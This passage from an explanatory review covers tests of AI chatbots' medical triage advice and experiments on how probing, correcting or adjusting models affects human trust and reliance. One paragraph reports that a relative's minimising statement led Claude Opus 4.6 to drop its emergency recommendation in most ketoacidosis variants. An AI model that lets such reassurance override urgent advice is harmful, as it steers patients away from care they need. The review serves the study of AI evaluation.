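|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
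| Mount Sinai's original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

A language model was instructed to rewrite the vignettes without adding or removing any facts. A physician with emergency experience then compared each rewrite with its original, and the team replaced eight of the 60, mostly because the new wording changed how urgent the case seemed.

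Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across the formats. The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. But when the models answered the patient-style messages, requiring a letter raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Under-triage of the emergency vignettes varied much more, though it came from the same two diagnoses as Mount Sinai's figure.

### When "today" has no letter

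The 50% figure makes the free-text answers look more alarming than they were. Two language models assigned each answer one of the four letters, and every answer to an emergency case that they scored too low received a C, for care within 24 to 48 hours. For the asthma patient without objective data, the answers typically advised being seen the same day, within hours, at an urgent care clinic or emergency room. Mount Sinai's scale has no letter for that advice, which is more urgent than C but doesn't fully match D.

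Many answers were also conditional, which a single letter cannot represent. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. About 60% of all free-text answers to patient-style messages made more urgent care depend on missing information, and 37% asked the patient at least one question.

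The format may have changed the advice as well as its score. When the models had to answer the same ketoacidosis message with a letter, they chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. A patient who reads "go now" may behave differently from one who reads "check your ketones first". Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects, because each format produced a new response. They could partly separate them by having several physicians score the same free-text answer on Mount Sinai's scale and on another scale that includes "today".

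They also asked the physician who had checked the rewrites to judge a sample of answers. The physician rated 20 of 23 as safe and did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency room. This was one person's opinion, and three physicians at Mount Sinai had used guidelines to reach the opposite conclusion. But the disagreement matters because asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 original errors. If "see a doctor today" were acceptable for that patient, the errors would be less serious, although ChatGPT Health's advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would still allow a longer wait.

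### Why the replication reversed the earlier result

Free text helped in the 17-scenario study and hurt slightly in the 60-vignette study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons:

- The cases differed. The 17 scenarios included a much more obvious case of ketoacidosis, with vomiting, rapid breathing and three days without insulin.
- The earlier comparison changed several things at once, including the general instructions to the model and, in some messages, the amount of information.
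- Converting prose to a letter can lower the score, and this had a larger effect on the Mount Sinai cases, where many answers fell between C and D.

Their own results show that answering in free text can improve or worsen the same model's performance on the same diagnosis, depending on the case. GPT-5.2 did far better in free text on the asthma case they had written. On Mount Sinai's asthma case without objective data, it chose the emergency room in all 16 variants when it had to pick a letter, but when the researchers removed the answer instructions, neither of its two free-text answers counted as an emergency recommendation.

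In an earlier version of the paper, the Macquarie researchers blamed the format rather than the models' ability. They have since changed the title and say their evidence does not support the general claim that natural conversation improves triage performance. They maintain that the format is part of what such a test measures, and their data support this well.

Their results do not overturn the findings on ChatGPT Health. The product's instructions and safety features may make it behave differently from the models they tested. They also used only one of the 16 variants in the main comparison. On those same 60 prompts, ChatGPT Health had been 80.0% accurate, close to the other models' 81.8%, and had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes.

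In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health correctly recommended the emergency room in the unedited variant without objective data but gave the wrong advice in the other 15 variants. Anyone who submitted only that simplest variant would have concluded that the chatbot handled the case well. The edits may have had little effect on average, but repeating the case with small changes exposed the fault.

The minimising statement also affected some of the other models. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues submitted all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without the statement but in only 1 of the 8 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. Mount Sinai found a significant effect only in borderline cases, but a relative's reassurance can evidently sway some models in a clear emergency.

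### The same scale on other systems

In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence on the Mount Sinai cases. OpenEvidence is a reference tool for physicians that looks up medical sources before answering. Two of the researchers, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, according to Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. All of these errors occurred when the prompt gave only symptoms. The emergencies again came from only two diagnoses, so the comparison shows that the tools handled those cases differently but shows little about emergencies in general.

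Weilnhammer and colleagues used a very similar four-level scale for psychiatric cases. They gave 15 chatbots 112 cases each, of which 28 were emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. The 95% interval for the under-triage rate, adjusted for the repeated use of the same cases and chatbots, was 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating the 415 trials as independent would have given roughly 4% to 8%. The Mount Sinai study had two emergency diagnoses, too few to give a useful interval with this kind of adjustment.

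They also asked the chatbots for a one-sentence recommendation without listing the four levels. The share of missed emergencies fell slightly, to 3.8%. The format mattered much less here than in the Macquarie asthma case, perhaps because the messages contained every fact the decision required. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a companion to the Macquarie paper, examined smaller models that researchers can download and inspect. Some did better with multiple choice than with free text, and one did worse. Shuffling which letter stood for which triage level brought that model's accuracy back to about what it was in free text, so the original lettering had apparently caused part of the problem. A physician using a public chatbot can run the same check by relabelling the options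 and asking again.

No retest of ChatGPT Health itself appears to have been published as of October 2026. Mount Sinai said in February that its team planned to test updated versions, and it has released the original prompts, so others with access could do the same. The January figures describe a version of the product that was only a few days old.

### Whether expert cases predict public use

In both the New York and Sydney studies, researchers decided what to tell the chatbot. A member of the public has to decide which symptoms to mention and then understand the reply.

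Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, describes the design of a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Adults received common medical scenarios and had to decide whether and how to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a language model or whatever other resources they would normally consult. The model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice when it received the scenarios directly, but it was far less accurate when participants supplied the information.

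The participants left out details or misunderstood the first reply. The models also gave too much weight to a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. Both the participants and the models therefore contributed to the drop, and a test with complete cases would have missed problems with each.

A hypothetical example shows how these losses add up. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice 90% of the time when the patient mentions the most important symptom and 40% of the time otherwise. If 70% of patients mention it, the chatbot gives the right advice in

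0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

of conversations. If one patient in five then misunderstands or ignores correct advice, only 60% end up doing the right thing because of it. A physician who always mentions the symptom would measure 90%.

Bean's results support Mount Sinai's argument that tidy cases can make a chatbot seem better than it is. They do not prove that ChatGPT Health would do worse with real patients, since it might ask the wheezing patient a question that leads to the right advice. Both OpenAI and the Macquarie researchers rely on this possibility, but neither the New York nor the Sydney study tested it. A failure on an expert's case is still worth investigating because the chatbot had been given the facts, but a pass is weaker evidence because a patient may not supply them.

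The participants in Bean's study were also acting out scenarios, not seeking help for themselves. Someone who is actually struggling to breathe may write less than a participant, or may call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot, a possibility that one of the Mount Sinai paper's reviewers raised.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that falls between a single prompt and a study with volunteers. The tester writes the patient's answers in advance and reveals each one only if the chatbot asks for it. A physician could do this through an ordinary web page. The asthma patient might begin by mentioning only a wheeze, and disclose the four inhaler doses when the chatbot asks about treatment. The physician would record whether the chatbot asked and what it finally advised. This would answer OpenAI's objection about follow-up questions, but testing whether patients understand the advice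 would still require people who do not already know the right answer.

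## Experiments on whether probing a model changes trust

The cardiologist who painted over a pacemaker became more confident in the detector, but he might have gained as much confidence from watching someone else use it. To isolate the effect of probing, researchers have to randomly assign some people to interact with a model and others only to view it. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly with members of the public.

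### Adjusting an applicant's grades

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. The participants studied an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The algorithm was a simple linear model that added up weighted scores for attributes such as grades and test results.

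The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The control group saw only a list of the attributes. Two groups scrolled through fixed applicant profiles, and two could change a profile and watch the decision update. In each pair, one group also had a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision. The group that could change profiles but had no chart was doing black-box testing.

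A 12-question quiz then measured how well participants understood the algorithm. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of some attributes and asked, for example, what raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would do. A quiz for physicians would need a similar precaution, because they could answer many questions about a diagnostic model from medical knowledge alone.

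| What participants had | Quiz score (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (of 7) | Trust (of 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

By these averages, people with adjustable profiles answered about 1.6 more questions correctly than people with fixed ones. Cheng and colleagues put the gain at about two questions, apparently because they counted the control group as having fixed profiles. Participants with adjustable profiles also spent about four minutes longer on the task, which may explain part of the gain.

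Average trust differed by only about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale between adjustable and fixed profiles, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4. A large effect on trust is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

The participants' comments suggest why better understanding didn't raise their trust. Some objected to any algorithm making such decisions. One thought the algorithm was reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Editing profiles could not answer that objection. Others distrusted the unnamed attributes, which were included only for the quiz. A physician deciding whether to consult a diagnostic model has a narrower question, so testing might affect that physician's trust more.

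The experiment didn't measure reliance. The researchers had generated the applicants from summary statistics, so they had no record of who later succeeded and couldn't tell when a participant should have rejected the algorithm's advice.

### Editing a defendant's record

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) measured decisions with known outcomes. They recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and guessing a person's profession from a short biography.

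Some participants received static help, which consisted of the model's prediction and coloured highlights on the features behind it. Others received interactive help, which also let them change a defendant's age or number of previous arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Another group had no help. The rest had static or interactive help while they learned the task, and then a simpler kind or none when they made their decisions.

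Each participant judged ten cases like those in the model's training data and ten unlike them. Liu and colleagues created the unfamiliar cases by training the models only on defendants over about 25 and testing them on younger ones. For the profession task, they trained on longer biographies and used shorter ones as the unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of people without help and of the model alone.

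| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models did worse on unfamiliar cases, so people had more errors to catch there. But being able to edit cases didn't significantly change accuracy on either familiar or unfamiliar cases, nor did it significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the release task, people who could edit records while deciding agreed with wrong predictions most often, although not significantly more often than people given static help.

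Participants who could edit cases were nevertheless more likely to call the model's help useful in both defendant tasks, but there was no significant difference in the profession task. Finding a tool useful is not quite the same as trusting it, and Liu and colleagues didn't use a trust questionnaire. They describe agreement with a displayed prediction as trust, but it measures reliance.

In the release task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. This does not show that they detected the model's errors or recognized cases it was poorly suited to, because the same difference appeared among participants who never saw its predictions. In that group, "agreement" only means that a participant happened to reach the same answer as the model.

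Editing may also have drawn attention to the wrong things. In the release task, participants with interactive help were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name previous convictions. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often and the severity of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases. This analysis was exploratory, and race was among the strongest predictors in the reoffending data, which may partly explain why participants named it more often.

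Some people also had little idea what to test. In a pilot with 15 students, several ignored the editing tools unless prompted, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". The medical students who tried the heartbeat editor had a similar difficulty. A judge or probation officer might have more specific expectations to check, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that online workers do not represent judges.

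### Watching a model make mistakes

People who test a model often see it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) examined how people react to seeing such mistakes, in five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

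In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. That person was the participant in most of the studies and someone else in the last. Participants could not change the model's inputs, so these studies measured the effect of seeing errors, not of probing.

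People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing a person's errors did not consistently reduce confidence in that person, even though people made larger errors than the model.

Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in one study.

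Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The researchers had introduced the model as sophisticated, but in the first study its forecasts came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time. The participants' own forecasts were that close about 14% of the time, though, so those who rejected the model usually earned less than they would have by using it.

A specialist could make the same mistake after testing a model. Someone who submits difficult cases will see a higher error rate than an ordinary user, and may conclude that the model is worse than the alternative. Having colleagues judge the same cases without the model would help. The skin classifier's results in the dermatologists' test looked less bad when compared with those of physicians who saw only photographs.

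*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes later experiments in which the effect disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. But a moderate advantage may not be enough to prevent the effect. In the airline task, seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it, even though its average error was about half that of the participants (4.4 ranks against 8.3 in the larger study).

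### Being asked to correct a model

Shared interfaces often ask testers to report errors or correct them. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tests how giving such feedback affects trust. In the experiment, 153 online workers saw 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand, with errors in 18 photographs.

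Every participant said whether the boxes in each photograph were right. About half also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers falsely told these participants that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. Depending on the group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

Participants then rated statements such as "The system performs reliably". Those who had corrected errors trusted the system less, by a little under half a standard deviation, and thought it was less accurate, although they had seen the same number of errors as everyone else. The effect did not depend on whether the system appeared to improve, so even people whose corrections seemed to work trusted it less than people who had made none. The researchers suggest that fixing an error makes it easier to remember.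 Participants may also have resented the extra work.

In that experiment, the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning from them. To separate the effects of correcting and of that belief, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, added two groups. One group made corrections without being told that the system would learn, and the other was told that it would learn but only marked photographs right or wrong.

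With 107 participants, including some from 2020, the belief that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. The paper's abstract still states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. An experiment of this size would miss an effect as large as the one from 2020 about a third of the time, so the new result weakens the case for that effect but does not rule it out.

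Honeycutt and colleagues also ran two experiments with text, one with 144 online workers and one with 94 computer science students. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that mattered most. Some participants only reviewed the results, some corrected wrong labels, and some also replaced the highlighted words with their own choices. Neither form of feedback significantly affected trust.

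The researchers think the difference comes from the kind of correction. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so drawing a new one means fixing an obvious mistake. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like teaching. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, participants read 45 passages instead of viewing 90 photographs. No experiment varied only how subjective the correction was.

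If the explanation is right, the effect on a radiologist would depend on the task. Redrawing a tumour's outline is like fixing a box, and ranking the reasons for a diagnosis is like choosing words. The cardiologist pressed a button to flag a wrong answer, which takes less effort than either task and is closer to what the comparison group did in the face experiment.

In the 2026 experiment, perceived accuracy fell over the three rounds of photographs and rose over the three rounds of text, even though the system was 80% accurate in every round. This drift occurred whether or not people gave feedback. A study that measured physicians' opinions before and after a testing session, without a comparison group, could easily attribute similar drift to the testing.

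### Having some control over the answer

People seem more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast 20 outcomes, such as students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants chose between their own forecasts and a model's. The researchers told them the model's average error, which was 17.5 percentiles in the first study.

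| Study | Participants | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | 288 | None | 32% |
| | | Replace up to 10 of 20 | 73% |
| | | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 2 (airline passengers) | 1,040 | None | 47% |
| | | Replace up to 10 of 20 | 77% |
| | | Adjust each by up to 5 ranks | 75% |
| 3 (students) | 816 | None | 47% |
| | | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
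| | | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The participant totals for the first two studies include a further group that saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

The amount of control made little difference to how many people chose the model. Nearly as many chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though a change of two can barely improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. Participants also didn't use all the freedom they had. Those who could adjust by two percentiles moved the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

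People who could make small adjustments generally forecast better, mainly because more of them used the model. Larger changes were riskier. In the second study, the group that could replace ten forecasts outright did no better than the group that could change nothing.

Participants used the model more, but did not clearly trust it more. In their first three studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in confidence in the model or in estimates of its accuracy. Participants apparently became more willing to use the model without thinking that it was better. A fourth study, with 818 people, examined what happened after participants had used the model. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of errors, more likely to choose the model again and more likely to believe that it was better at forecasting than they were.

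These studies offer limited evidence about testing because participants changed the model's outputs, not its inputs. They therefore learned nothing about how it would respond to a different case. In the first three studies, participants also chose whether to use the model before adjusting anything.

The results don't necessarily conflict with the loss of trust in the face experiment. Dietvorst's participants made changes to improve forecasts that would determine their own pay, while Honeycutt's did extra work to fix a system they would never use again. The studies also measured different outcomes, willingness to use a model in the first and trust in the second. A radiologist might be more willing to use software because she can overrule it, and still trust it less after a month of correcting its outlines. Physicians can usually reject a diagnostic model's advice, so a test page may add little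 to the control they already have.

### Whether the results apply to experts

Cheng, Liu, Honeycutt, Dietvorst and their colleagues did not recruit specialists in the fields their models covered. Honeycutt's computer science students knew more about software than most people, but they were only sorting textbook passages.

Experts may benefit more from editing inputs because they have expectations to test, as the physicians who used the heartbeat editor did. Experts also seem better at judging individual outputs. The paper on the 2020 face experiment cites work by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts were more likely than novices to examine a system's answers before deciding whether to rely on them.

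On the other hand, experts may be quicker than less knowledgeable people to dismiss a model that outperforms them. *Algorithm Aversion* cites a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which more knowledgeable people relied less on an algorithm and performed worse as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. This comparison is between separate studies, so it is only suggestive, but it is relevant because a specialist testing a diagnostic model usually compares it with her own judgement.

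People can value an interactive tool more without making better decisions, and this is the finding that seems most likely to generalize. The pathologists rated their trust higher with search controls than with a plain results page, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The clinicians in the 2025 sepsis experiment also became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. The less experienced clinicians seemed to resist wrong predictions less often with the interactive version, so hands-on use may not make people more critical.

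The gains in understanding may not carry over to chatbots. Cheng's participants studied a linear model, in which raising an attribute always moves the score in the same direction, so a few edits can reveal a lot about it. A chatbot can respond differently to the same edit in another case, or even to the same question asked twice, so a physician would need many more attempts to learn as much.

None of the clinician studies on heartbeats, tissue images or sepsis randomly assigned some experts to test a model freely on their own cases and others only to watch a demonstration. The researchers chose the cases, and most participants used both versions of the tool. These studies can compare interfaces but cannot show whether half an hour of unrestricted testing makes a physician's trust more accurate.

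An experiment that could show this would have both groups judge the same new cases afterwards, including some on which the model is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between the groups, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

*n* = 16*σ*² / *δ*²

people in each group, where *σ* is the standard deviation between individuals. In the heartbeat study, the standard deviation of agreement with wrong predictions was about 0.25. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would therefore take about 100 physicians per group, compared with 14 participants in the heartbeat study and 17 in the sepsis study.

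The researchers could use fewer physicians if each one judged more wrong predictions. The heartbeat study had only four wrong predictions per condition. At an agreement rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25 in each physician's agreement rate. With 16 wrong predictions each, that standard deviation would fall by half, to 0.125. If physicians differed little in other ways, about 25 per group would then be enough.
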